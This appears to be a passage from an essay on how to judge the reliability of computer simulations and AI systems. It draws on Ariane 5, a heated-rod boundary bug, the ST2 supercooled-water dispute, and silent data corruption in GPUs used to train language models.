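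Now suppose that engineers want to use the same model in a monsoon climate, and that their program could be either of two versions, identical except that one contains a forgotten line capping daily rainfall at 100 millimetres. No day in the old regions was that wet, so both versions gave the same 1,000 answers, 990 of them right. In the monsoon climate, the version with the cap leaves out some of the rain on every day that exceeds it. The engineers can't tell from the record which version they have, but someone who read that line would know.

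The engineers could also collect new cases. If the model makes no errors in about 300 monsoon seasons, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate there is below 1%. With 30 reservoirs and one season a year, that takes ten years, or longer if neighbouring reservoirs tend to fill or fail together. They should also keep the new cases separate from the old, because the overall accuracy could hide failures in the monsoon region. If a tenth of the uses are in that region and the model is right in only half of those, its overall accuracy falls only from 99% to 94%.

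### When conditions change

Durán describes the failure of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which was caused by a mistake very like the forgotten line. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Its guidance software came from the earlier Ariane 4 and had tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity in a 16-bit format that can't hold anything above 32,767. The software had worked on Ariane 4, and nobody had adequately checked that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

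Durán proposes conditional reliability, under which a method's good record counts in a new setting only if the conditions that made it reliable still hold there. A face-recognition program may work well until people start wearing surgical masks. Durán recommends suspending trust in the program until the masks come off or someone adapts it, rather than declaring it permanently unreliable.

This is good advice, but it again requires knowing something about how the program works. Masks matter because the program measures distances between the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw. If it had relied only on the eyes, masks might have made no difference. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) discusses a similar case, a system that has learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms become rarer and the system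 gets worse. Its users can't easily foresee this unless they know that it relies on those symptoms.

Ratti and Zuchowski distinguish a system's reliability in the context where developers built and tested it from its reliability in a new one, a distinction they say computational reliabilism lacks. Their model is medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have established the dose, the kind of patient and the outcome to expect. Developers could likewise document a system's data, hardware, users and purpose, so that others can judge whether a new setting is similar enough. Ratti and Zuchowski think that full transparency is then unnecessary. They may be right, but documentation helps only if the developers recorded the feature that turns out to matter, and nobody would have recorded the forgotten line.

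### Rare but serious errors

Humphreys's definition of opacity supports premise 1, but he opposes premise 2. Durán quotes a 2004 passage in which Humphreys says that "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" in computational science. But in a 2020 lecture, Humphreys objected that counting successes isn't enough to show that a program is reliable. Naming one innocent person barely changes the success rate of a program that identifies suspects from photographs, yet Humphreys thinks it can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable.

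Durán replies that people should first find out what kind of error it was. One suggestion is to rerun the program under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, it may have been bad luck, and the program can still be considered reliable. Rerunning could help distinguish a temporary hardware fault from a bug, but it doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed, and, as Durán concedes, some runs can't be repeated.

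For systematic errors, Durán says people must give up a ground for trusting the program once a better ground is available that would undermine their belief in its output. Other errors arise because nobody thought of the relevant check. For example, NarxCare, an American system that assesses patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were in her name. For such errors, Durán relies on debate among the people concerned, who can cross-check critical cases and overrule the program.

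Humphreys's objection seems strongest where one failure shows that a whole class of runs will also fail. The Ariane 5 explosion showed that the software would fail on any flight with a similar path. A misidentified face might mean that the system fails on all faces photographed from one side, or it might be one of the errors expected at a 99% success rate.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the success rate a process needs to count as reliable rises with the moral stakes. They borrow a well-known example in which a person remembers that the bank is open on Saturdays. The memory seems good enough for knowledge if missing the bank means a small fine, but if it means disaster, the person ought to look up the opening hours. Philosophers who want to keep knowledge separate from practical concerns would say that the person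 knows in both cases but should be more careful in the second. Either way, a 1% failure rate might be acceptable for planning irrigation but too high for deciding whether to evacuate a valley.

### Machine learning

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and sorts the grounds for trust into three types: technical performance, fit with established science, and acceptance after debate and testing in the relevant communities. Durán also says that reliability is a propensity, so it depends on what a system would do over an appropriate range of cases as well as on what it has done. Judging reliability this way still requires someone to choose the appropriate range.

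The main example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photos and reported an AUC of 0.954, which is the chance that the network ranks a random photo from the criminal group above a random photo from the other group. Durán misreads this score as meaning that the network classified about 95% of the photos correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

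Durán nevertheless judges the network unreliable, because it has no connection to any theory of crime. That verdict is surely right, but it is hard to justify by counting successes. If the network were right about 95% of new faces, a strict reliabilist would have to accept its output. Durán may mean that what is known about crime gives a strong reason to expect the network to fail on other photos. The verdict would then still be about reliability, measured over a wider class of cases. If Durán instead means that a result needs scientific backing however often the system is right, the view adds a requirement and is no longer reliabilism.

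Another difficulty critics have raised is that developers keep updating these systems. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) examines what clinicians should do when they disagree with a medical system that has changed. A reliabilist could tell them to defer to whichever party is more reliable, but most experts do not claim that the systems are better than human specialists, so the advice doesn't settle the disagreement. An update also raises the reference class problem again, because the track record comes from the old version and the new one may behave differently.

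Schmidt and Blatt add that a computer's output doesn't become a belief until a person interprets it, so the reliability of the process depends on the person too. They describe a robot that helps police search a suspected bomb laboratory by mapping the radiation. Its designers built the map for radiation from solid objects. An officer who knows this will be careful in a room where something has spilled, but one who doesn't may walk in, so the same map is part of a reliable process for the first officer and an unreliable one for the second. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also considers people and systems together, and treats how well they complement each other as one more ground for trust within computational reliabilism.

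### How much inspection reliability needs

In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) argues that judging a system's reliability requires knowing some of its internal features, and that opacity about errors is a separate problem. Schmidt and Blatt agree that external evidence can't replace all knowledge of a system's internals. Most users can't evaluate a system themselves, so they have to rely on certifiers. Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which is far less detailed than a record of every step and describes the system's main parts, how they work together, and which problems its developers foresaw.

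Ratti and Zuchowski describe a case that supports this modest demand. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported that a machine-learning system could detect cancer from traces of microbes in tumour samples with 95% to 100% accuracy. Gihawi and colleagues showed in 2023 that the finding was invalid. Many of the supposed microbial sequences were human DNA, misidentified because databases of microbial genomes contain a lot of mislabelled human sequences. Some of the microbes the system relied on were known only from extreme environments where no human lives. To find this out, Gihawi and colleagues needed to know what the system's inputs were and where such data tend to go wrong, but they didn't need to follow its arithmetic.

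So premise 2 is too strong. It should require only that someone has examined the features on which the claim of reliability depends. These features vary from model to model. For the reservoir model they include the line that cuts off the rain, and for Ariane 5 they included the size of one stored number. Identifying them requires knowing how such programs usually fail.

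## Errors in boundary conditions, numerical methods and code

Someone can check every line of a program, find nothing wrong, and still miss an error. The compiler or processor may be faulty, a necessary line may be missing, or a correct formula may be applied to something it doesn't fit.

### A heated rod

A steel rod 65 cm long, insulated along its sides and at its right end, starts at 100 degrees throughout. Ice water then keeps the left end at 0. Heat leaves through the left end and nothing replaces it, so the whole rod eventually cools to 0.

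A program might store the temperature at 11 points along the rod and repeatedly apply this rule:

new value = old value + r × (left neighbour + right neighbour − 2 × old value)

The number r depends on the material, the spacing of the points and the time step. The rule needs a neighbour on each side, so the loop runs from point 2 to point 10, and the programmer must write separate lines for the ends. The line for the left end sets point 1 to 0. The line for the insulated right end should copy the value of point 10 to point 11, so that no temperature difference drives heat across the end.

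Suppose the programmer forgets that last line. Point 11 then stays at 100 for the whole run, as if someone had attached a heater. The rod settles into an even slope from 0 to 100, with 50 in the middle. The exact solutions for the two cases give these midpoint temperatures:

| Hours | Right end insulated | Right end stuck at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 58.8 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 50.5 |
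| 10 | 7.6 | 50.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 50.0 |

After an hour the two curves differ by less than 0.2 degrees, so a short test run would probably not separate them. Both fall smoothly and stay between 0 and 100. A finer grid doesn't expose the error either, because the faulty program passes a convergence test by approaching the exact solution of the wrong problem.

Comparing the heat the rod loses with the heat that flows out does expose the fault. In the correct run, the two are equal, and all the heat leaves on the left. In the faulty run, heat still flows out long after the rod has stopped cooling, so heat must also be coming in somewhere.

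If a program holds one end at a temperature of 100 when the specification calls for an insulated end, it has a coding error, similar to the array-index errors that Hatton found in seismic packages. If the modeller misunderstood the apparatus and wrote "held at 100" into the specification, the program correctly implements a wrong model, but its output is the same.

### The edge of a box of water

Boundaries in research codes can be much harder to picture. A simulation of liquid water may follow only a few hundred molecules in a box. To avoid a surface, modellers surround the box with copies of itself. Electric forces reach across many copies, so they still have to decide what lies beyond the last one, such as a conductor or a vacuum.

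The choice of boundary condition came under suspicion in a dispute about ST2, a widely studied model of water. Limmer and Chandler (2011) reported in *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* that very cold ST2 water forms only one liquid, whereas other groups had found two. Poole, Bowles and Saika-Voivod (2012) pointed out in *Free energy surface of ST2 water near the liquid-liquid phase transition* that Limmer and Chandler had used a conducting boundary, while another group had used a vacuum boundary. The suspicion was reasonable because the treatment of boundaries and long-range forces can change a simulation's outcome qualitatively, as Palmer, Poole and colleagues note in *Advances in Computational Studies of the Liquid-Liquid Transition in Water*.

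In Part II of *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition is a Liquid-Solid Transition in Atomistic Models* (2013), Limmer and Chandler found that the liquid was denser and ice less stable with an insulating boundary, but they still found only one liquid. Palmer, Debenedetti and colleagues (2014), who had found two liquids, objected that Limmer and Chandler had simulated only a conducting boundary and had calculated the results for other boundaries from that simulation, using a correction formula that often converges badly.

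Limmer and Chandler were right on this point. Their program contained a different error, and after the other side corrected it, the program showed two liquids with the conducting boundary too. The boundary condition was an obvious thing to suspect partly because both sides had published it, but the actual error was in something that neither of Limmer and Chandler's papers disclosed.

### Step length and rounding

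The time step can also cause errors when the code is correct. In the rod program, r is proportional to the time step. If a point at 100 degrees has neighbours at 0 and r is 0.25, the point's next value is 50. If the time step is 2.4 times as long, r is 0.6 and the next value is −20, which is colder than anything in the rod. Such errors grow at every step and soon make the output nonsensical, so people notice them. A time step that is short enough to keep the run stable but too long for accuracy is more dangerous, because the output looks normal, as it did with the ten-step coffee program.

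Shorter steps reduce this discretization error but can make rounding error worse. Suppose a program stores an ocean temperature of 10 degrees in single precision. Near 10, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00000095 apart, and the computer rounds anything in between to the nearer one. If the water should warm by 0.5 degrees over a century, each of the 1.75 million half-hour steps should add about 0.00000029 degrees. That is less than half the gap, so every addition rounds back to 10, and the stored temperature is still 10 degrees after a century.

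If the water should warm by 1 degree per century, each step should add 0.00000057 degrees. The computer rounds this up to the gap between adjacent stored values, so the ocean warms by 1.67 degrees. The line of code that adds the change to the temperature is correct in both runs. With six-hour steps, the first ocean would warm by 0.56 degrees, which is much closer to the correct value. Storing the temperature with 16 digits makes the error negligible, but a reader cannot tell from the formula that this is necessary.

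### Time steps in simulated water

Molecular dynamics programs calculate the force on each atom, move all the atoms forward by a tiny step in time, and repeat. The bonds in a water molecule vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (fs), or millionths of a billionth of a second, so a program needs very short steps to follow them. Since the 1970s, programmers have often treated the molecule as rigid so that they can use a longer step, commonly 2 fs.

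Asthagiri and Beck (2023), in *Equilibration between Translational and Rotational Modes in Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, tested whether this is safe. They relied on equipartition, a law of statistical mechanics under which each independent way of moving has an average kinetic energy of kT/2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A rigid molecule can move in three directions (translation) and rotate about three axes, so on average half its kinetic energy should be in rotation. The temperatures calculated from translation and from rotation should therefore be equal.

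The rotational and translational temperatures agreed only with a step of 0.5 fs. With steps of 1 fs or more, rotation was colder than translation, and the gap widened as the step grew. This happened because hydrogen atoms are very light, so the molecule's rotation changes almost as quickly as its bonds would vibrate. Freezing the bonds removed the vibration but not the fast rotation. Rahman and Stillinger, who pioneered these simulations, had used a step of about 0.4 fs in 1971 for this reason.

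The study began when Asthagiri noticed that the average temperature in some simulation logs was about 1 degree below the target. The rate at which molecules diffuse was hardly affected, but the entropy change from making a small cavity in the water was −12.8 calories per mole per degree with 0.5 fs steps and −18.6 with 2 fs steps, a difference of nearly 50%. At room temperature, the errors in energy and entropy cancelled, so the free energy of the same cavity was about the same for both steps. Testing the program only on that free energy would not have revealed the problem.

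Some researchers argue that the temperatures are misleading because, with long time steps, the velocities these programs report aren't quite the right quantities for calculating them. That could explain part of the gap between rotational and translational temperatures, but it can't explain why quantities that don't depend on measured velocities also change.

Long time steps can change the density of simulated water. Real water is densest at 277 K (4 °C). In *Equipartition and the temperature of maximum density of TIP4/2005 water*, Asthagiri, Pinheiro dos Santos and Beck (2025) simulated 32,768 molecules of a popular water model. The simulated water was also densest at 277 K with time steps of 0.25 or 0.5 fs, but at 273 K with 2 fs and 269 K with 4 fs. Another 2025 study by the group found that long steps also make the liquid take up too much volume at a given pressure.

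Asthagiri and colleagues repeated the simulations with other software packages, whose arithmetic ranged from single to mixed precision. The packages agreed with each other at short time steps but not at long ones, so rounding is an unlikely cause. An earlier study by another group had used 2 fs steps and reported a density maximum at 277 ± 3 K, which matches experiment to within its error. But its densities were close to the incorrect ones that Asthagiri and colleagues got with the same faulty step.

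Like the ten-step coffee program, these simulations pass code verification but fail solution verification. Such faults can persist through convention. Some thermostats, the routines that hold a simulation at its target temperature, also break equipartition. *Anomalous effects of velocity rescaling algorithms* (2018) reports that the use of two suspect thermostats kept growing after researchers had demonstrated the problem.

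### One liquid or two

The dispute over ST2, a computer model of water, lasted seven years. Very pure water can stay liquid tens of degrees below 0 °C, but at around −40 °C it freezes almost instantly. In the early 1990s a group led by the physicist Gene Stanley proposed that water has a second critical point in this region. Below the temperature of that point, water could exist as two distinct liquids, one denser than the other. This would explain several oddities of ordinary water, but the water froze too quickly for experiments to test the idea, so theorists used simulations.

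In a simulation, a phase appears as a basin in the free energy, F = −kT ln P, where P is the probability of finding the molecules in a given kind of state. The more often the molecules visit a state, the lower its free energy. If a plot of free energy against density has two liquid basins, the model has two liquids.

Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) describes a dispute between two groups that simulated ST2, a model of water. By 2009 Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton had found two liquids in the model. At a conference in spring 2011, David Chandler of Berkeley presented simulations of the same model, run by a graduate student, David Limmer, that showed only one. The two groups first looked for the cause together, and agreed to exchange fixed arrangements of molecules to check that they were using the same model. This check was sensible but couldn't have exposed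 the error, because molecules in a fixed arrangement have no velocities.

Relations soured in 2012, when the Princeton group decided to publish before the two sides had agreed. The Berkeley group argued that Princeton's runs were too short, so the supposed second liquid was ice that hadn't finished forming. Jeremy Palmer, whom Debenedetti had hired to speed up the Princeton code, made it three or four times faster, and the longer runs still showed no ice. By 2014 the Princeton group had found two liquids with six different methods. At a meeting in Bristol in 2013, Chandler challenged Palmer to say what was wrong with the Berkeley results, and Palmer suggested a bug, though this was only a guess at that point.

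The published numbers contained clues to the error. Palmer and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the Berkeley results put the melting point of ice about 40 degrees too low. They also found that ice was more stable than the liquid by 742 joules per mole, whereas the Berkeley figure under similar conditions was 66. Chandler gave a best estimate of 400, but they replied that this was for a different version of the model. Both discrepancies would be expected if the Berkeley water was about 40 degrees hotter than its stated temperature. Ice would then appear to melt 40 degrees too low, and at any stated temperature it would be closer to melting, so its stability advantage over the liquid would be smaller. In 2014, though, Palmer and colleagues still described the differences as unexplained.

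The Princeton group asked for the Berkeley code in late 2013, but its requests went unanswered for more than two years. Limmer told Physics Today that he had been willing to share the code but lacked the time and staff to prepare it for outsiders. In early 2016, Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the scripts were "freely available upon request". The Princeton group requested them at once and, after an appeal to the journal's editors, received a working version.

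### Swapped velocities

The Berkeley program used hybrid Monte Carlo, which repeatedly gives the molecules random velocities suited to the target temperature, runs a short burst of molecular dynamics, and then accepts or rejects the new arrangement. The acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and e^(−ΔE/kT), where ΔE is the change in total energy, potential plus kinetic. This rule corrects for discretization error, so the steps can be long. Limmer and Chandler used steps of 5 to 30 fs and estimated that the method was 10 to 1,000 times more efficient than moving one molecule at a time.

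The velocities should come from the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, which describes how fast molecules move at a given temperature. The Berkeley code instead picked random pairs of molecules and swapped the velocities of their atoms. This would be harmless if the molecules were single points whose velocities already had the right distribution, because swapping velocities among identical particles doesn't change how common each velocity is. But ST2 molecules are rigid bodies that point in different directions, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

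Swapping velocities between molecules can destroy rotation while leaving translation intact. In a simplified example, each molecule is two balls joined by a stiff rod. Molecule A lies flat and is spinning, so its right ball is moving up and its left ball down. Molecule B stands upright. If the program gives the right ball's velocity to B's top ball and the left ball's velocity to B's bottom ball, B's two balls start to move apart. The rod can't stretch, so the program has to cancel this motion, and the spin is lost. If A had been moving sideways without spinning, both its balls would have had the same velocity, and B could have taken on that velocity unchanged.

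The Berkeley code had the same imbalance. Palmer and colleagues report that when the target temperature was 300 K, its starting velocities corresponded to about 597 K for translation and 3 K for rotation. These average 300 K, so checking only the total kinetic energy would not have revealed the error.

The acceptance rule didn't catch this error because it depends on the change in total energy during each burst, ΔE, which stays close to zero when the molecular dynamics is accurate, even if the starting velocities are too hot. The program therefore accepts nearly every arrangement. The target temperature appears in the rule but has almost no influence, so the arrangements take on the temperature of the velocities. The Berkeley case was more complicated because translation was too hot and rotation too cold, but the molecules still behaved as if they were tens of degrees hotter than intended.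 That put them above the critical temperature, where ST2 has only one liquid.

The error seemed to support the Berkeley explanation. Limmer and Chandler had argued that density settles much faster than molecular orientation, so researchers could mistake half-formed ice for a liquid in a short run. Palmer and colleagues attribute this difference in speed to the error, which made translation too hot and rotation too cold.

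According to *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition in Some Atomistic Models* (2018), three consistency checks from statistical mechanics easily detect the resulting errors. The velocities didn't follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the two temperatures differed, violating equipartition, and the potential energies at ordinary pressure disagreed with those from two independent programs. When the Princeton group replaced the swap with standard velocities, the program passed the checks and found two liquids. Under the same conditions, the original code still found one, as Limmer and Chandler had published. This comparison is much stronger evidence than the failed checks alone because it shows that the swap accounts for the disagreement.

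### Limmer's defence

The Princeton group submitted its findings in February 2017, and Chandler died that April. Limmer wrote a response at the journal's invitation, but it didn't pass peer review. *Comment on “The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition”*, by Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues, appeared in April 2018 without a rebuttal.

Limmer's defence, as he gave it to Physics Today, is that nothing in principle requires a program to choose its starting velocities in one particular way, and that many valid methods use invented dynamics to reach equilibrium faster. Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues (2017), in *Notes on the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, agree that other choices are possible, but only with a suitable acceptance rule. In general, the probability of acceptance has to be the smaller of 1 and

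[e^(−U′/kT) × P(v′)] / [e^(−U/kT) × P(v)]

U and U′ are the potential energies before and after the burst, v and v′ are the velocities, and the program draws velocities from the distribution P. For the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, P(v) is proportional to e^(−K/kT), where K is the kinetic energy, and the formula reduces to the standard rule. With any other distribution, the standard rule generally samples the wrong arrangements. For one particle on a spring, moved by a single step, Palmer and colleagues prove that no other distribution works with the standard rule.

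So Limmer is right about the method in general, but his program combined unusual velocities with the standard rule. The proof for the spring doesn't rule out that this combination could happen to work in a more complicated system, but the failed checks show that it didn't work here. Other groups have also reproduced the Princeton result. None of this shows that real water has two liquid forms, because ST2 only roughly imitates water. Debenedetti thinks experiments will have to settle that question.

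### What reading the code contributed

Referees couldn't have found the error by reading the papers more carefully, because the published description of the method was correct and the code didn't follow it. The 2011 paper describes the sampling method in a few lines. Limmer and Chandler's 2013 paper gives more detail and says that the molecules start with "Boltzmann distributed velocities", as they would in a correct program.

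Using well-known software did not prevent the error either. In 2016 Chandler defended the results partly by saying that they came from LAMMPS, a standard and well-documented simulation package. But the error was in how the Berkeley team had set up the velocities, and LAMMPS had no built-in command for hybrid Monte Carlo. *Hybrid Monte Carlo with LAMMPS* (Guo, Haji-Akbari and Palmer, 2018) presented a version of the method and the consistency checks used on it. LAMMPS added its own *fix hmc command*, which has an option for rigid molecules, only in July 2025.

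Palmer skimmed the structure of the Berkeley code rather than checking it line by line. He already had some idea of where people easily make mistakes, and within about a week he had picked out three or four suspicious places. Five years of comparing results without reading the code had not produced such a list. He and his colleagues then ran tests for a few months before they identified the one at fault.

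The equipartition check needs only the starting velocities. The Berkeley team could have printed these out in 2011 without reading the code or suspecting any particular line.

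## Faults in processors and compilers

The Berkeley error was in the program's source code. Reading the source code can't reveal a processor that makes arithmetic errors, or a compiler that translates a correct line into instructions that compute something else.

### A core that returned zero

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook lost files because of a faulty processor. Facebook compresses files that nobody is reading. Before unpacking a file, a program calculated its size and skipped it if the size was zero. The faulty processor gave a size of zero for some files that weren't empty, so the program never wrote them to the database.

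Engineers traced the problem to one machine and then to core 59, one of the independent processors on its chip. The whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ is 156, but this core returned 0 every time. It correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵², but for 1.1¹⁰⁷ it gave 32,809 instead of 26,854. The machine's logs contained nothing unusual. To find the faulty instruction, the engineers cut 430,000 lines of low-level code down to 60 that still produced the error.

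A processor represents binary digits as voltages on wires. A defect can hold a wire permanently at 0 or 1, which engineers call a stuck-at fault. Suppose a small multiplier has three output wires, for fours, twos and ones, and the middle one is stuck at 0. The product 2 × 3 should be 110, which is binary for 6, but the circuit gives 100, which is 4. A tester who tried only 2 × 2 would miss the fault, because the correct answer, 100, already has 0 as its middle digit.

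In a timing fault, a worn or badly made connection is too slow, so the next part of the circuit reads the wire before the new value arrives. This may happen only when the chip is hot or its voltage is low, so the same multiplication can be right one minute and wrong the next. Real errors also often affect more than one digit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a simulation study of faults in a graphics processing unit (GPU), found that single-bit errors were a minority of the bit errors.

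Silent data corruption is a wrong result that raises no error signal. A faulty multiplier can cause it because the chip usually has nothing to compare the multiplier's answer with. Memory is checked with an error-correcting code. When the hardware stores a number, it also stores a few extra bits calculated from that number. When it reads the number back, it recalculates these bits, and a mismatch means that something changed in storage. But if the multiplier produced 4 instead of 6, the memory stores 4 with the extra bits for 4, so the bits match. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) write in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the usual codes correct one changed bit and detect two, but can miss three or more.

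Meta estimated in 2025 that silent faults affect about one device in a thousand. The older kind of bit error, which cosmic rays can cause, affects about one in a million. According to *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025), at least ten times as many defective chips escape factory testing and reach data centres as the industry's published targets allow. At a rate of one in a thousand, about 16 of the 16,000 GPUs Meta used to train its Llama 3 language model would be faulty. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of that training to silent data corruption.

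### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

GPUs do most of the arithmetic in training a large neural network. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs from the clusters where ByteDance trains language models. Ten had failed when engineers tested them with real training work, and the other 13 had disrupted live training.

Some of these faults looked like ordinary bugs. In one case, a GPU wrote wrong values into an array, and the program crashed a few lines later, at a line that was correct. In another, the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, shot up. Engineers restarted that job repeatedly from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The loss spiked in the first two runs, stayed normal in the next two, and then spiked again in later runs, at different steps. A bug in the code would usually cause a spike at the same step each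 time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware.

Standard synthetic tests, such as hours of multiplying large matrices, missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. The faults depended on the operation, the number format and the input values. One GPU made errors in 32-bit arithmetic but none in the five other formats tested. Another made errors only when its inputs fell within certain ranges. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts showed nothing unusual.

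Testing before installation also missed most of these faults, because only 25% appeared before deployment. Another 25% appeared in the first two months, 10% within six months, and 40% about a year after deployment. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to wear. The percentages come from few devices, but they suggest that a GPU that passed its tests last year may need testing again.

The researchers also replayed the work that had exposed each fault and counted how often the GPU gave a wrong result. The error rate ranged from 100% down to 10⁻⁶ %, or once in 100 million replays. To have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest fault at least once, a tester would need about 300 million replays, which would take three and a half days per GPU at a thousand replays per second.

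A second ByteDance team measured how often this happens. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report 18 confirmed incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. For a job on 10,000 GPUs, that is about one every eight days, which fits Google's estimate of one every week or two during Gemini training. Most of the 18 set off none of the training software's usual alarms. On one faulty GPU, a matrix product that should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰ sometimes came out close to zero, large with the wrong sign, or infinite. When the team trained a small model 50 times with identical settings on a GPU with a known fault, only one run differed from the rest.

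### Finding the GPU by replay

If one GPU in 10,000 is faulty, engineers have to find it. Zheng and colleagues built SDCHunter, which repeats the suspicious part of the training and looks for the point where two copies of the computation start to differ.

The training must first be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give bit-for-bit identical outputs. Healthy GPUs don't normally work this way, because they add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and the order affects the rounding. The engineers fix the order of the additions and of the messages between machines. They also record random choices, such as the order of the data, so they can repeat them. These settings stay on during ordinary training because otherwise the replay wouldn't match the run that failed. They change the time per step by less than 0.01%.

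Large training jobs already run many copies of the network in parallel on different data. When something looks wrong, SDCHunter splits these copies into two halves and gives both halves the same batches. Each copy then has a counterpart in the other half that should produce exactly the same numbers.

Each copy is spread over a chain of GPUs. The first stage holds the first few layers of the network and passes its output to the second stage, and so on. At every boundary between stages, the software computes a hash, a short number that almost certainly changes if any digit of the data changes. If the twins' hashes agree after stage 1 and differ after stage 2, one of the twins made an error in stage 2. Engineers can find out which one by comparing both with a third copy on spare healthy machines. This phase takes fewer than 100 training steps and slows them by about 3%. The engineers then remove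 the suspect group of machines, and training resumes from a checkpoint within an hour.

The engineers look for the faulty GPU afterwards, while the main job continues. They replay the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, this time hashing every intermediate tensor (an array of numbers). Many tensors will differ because every later calculation uses the wrong value, but the first one that differs shows which operation failed and on which GPU. Hashing after every operation would make a run almost eight times as long, so the engineers do it only for the small group. Finally, they repeat the failed operation on that GPU until it goes wrong again.

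Heavy monitoring can hide faults. On two of the defective GPUs, it lowered the error rate, apparently because it changed the timing inside the chip.

SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs by the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper. They report that it detected 100% of the confirmed cases, compared with 20% to 37.5% for three offline tests. But the confirmed cases seem to be the same 40 GPUs, so any defective GPU that SDCHunter missed would not have been counted. Its 91% detection rate on errors that the researchers planted is more informative. The replay starts only after someone notices a problem, and a hundred steps seem too few to reproduce a fault that occurs once in 100 million replays, unless each step repeats the vulnerable operation a great many times.

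### Errors that fade and errors that stay in the weights

Faulty hardware often has no noticeable effect. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they miscalculated. They paired each one with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, using the same data and a compiler that fixed the order of the instructions. Healthy servers always produced identical results, so any difference came from the defective hardware.

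The worst server got 2.9% of the numbers in one type of layer wrong, while three made no errors in that test. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. Yet the errors had little effect on a single training step. They changed the gradient, which gives the direction and relative size of the change to each weight, by at most 5.1% of its size.

Over many steps, the loss on the faulty servers stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but the weights drifted apart. One server made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model began to drift quickly. Servers with rare errors drifted about as fast as servers with frequent ones. This suggests that hardware errors only start the divergence and training then enlarges it, much as CESM enlarges a tiny change in the starting temperatures.

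A model trained on a faulty server can end up with different weights and still perform about as well. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to answer multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, the model from the healthy server scored 90.8%. Most of the models from faulty servers scored about the same, and those that answered differently from the healthy model typically did so on about 5% of the questions. Shuffling the data differently on a healthy server changed 6.7% of the answers. On one faulty server, however, the loss spiked near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero. Models on other servers recovered from earlier spikes.

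Researchers can't choose where a real defect occurs, so some plant errors themselves. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a healthy GPU. Their 16-bit number format has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. This makes sense because flipping one exponent bit can multiply or divide a number by 2, 4, 16, 256 or far more.

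The effect of an error also depended on whether it occurred in the forward pass, which computes the network's output, or the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Errors in the forward pass sometimes made the loss jump, but it returned to normal at once. Errors in the backward pass directly corrupted the weights and did lasting damage. In the smallest model, repeated backward-pass errors raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, which set training back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps out of 10,000. Repeating any step whose weight changes looked abnormal brought the final loss back to 3.50. The researchers introduced far more errors than real hardware makes, and they switched the fault off during the repeated steps, so this was a favourable test of the remedy.

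*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that some errors in the forward pass also have lasting effects. A language model uses numbers called queries and keys to calculate attention scores, which determine how much information each word takes from the others, and numbers called values to carry that information. Errors in the queries and keys left the largest differences at the end of training, although they caused only small jumps in the loss. Errors in the values caused large jumps that faded. A later operation limits the attention scores to a fixed range, which hides the size of the error, but the model still learns from the wrong words.

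The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Xia and colleagues corrupted up to 100,000 numbers at a time and counted a difference as lasting if it exceeded the variation between identical healthy runs, about 0.0005 in the final loss. Altenbernd and colleagues compared their results with the variation between different random starts, about 0.006. An effect could be well above the first threshold but below the second.

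In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied faults that persist for the rest of a training run. They simulated defects in the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and copied the resulting error patterns into 7,664 training runs of two small models. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended within 1% of the normal perplexity. In one number format, with a fault at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without faults, but one run in twenty ended at 192 or worse.

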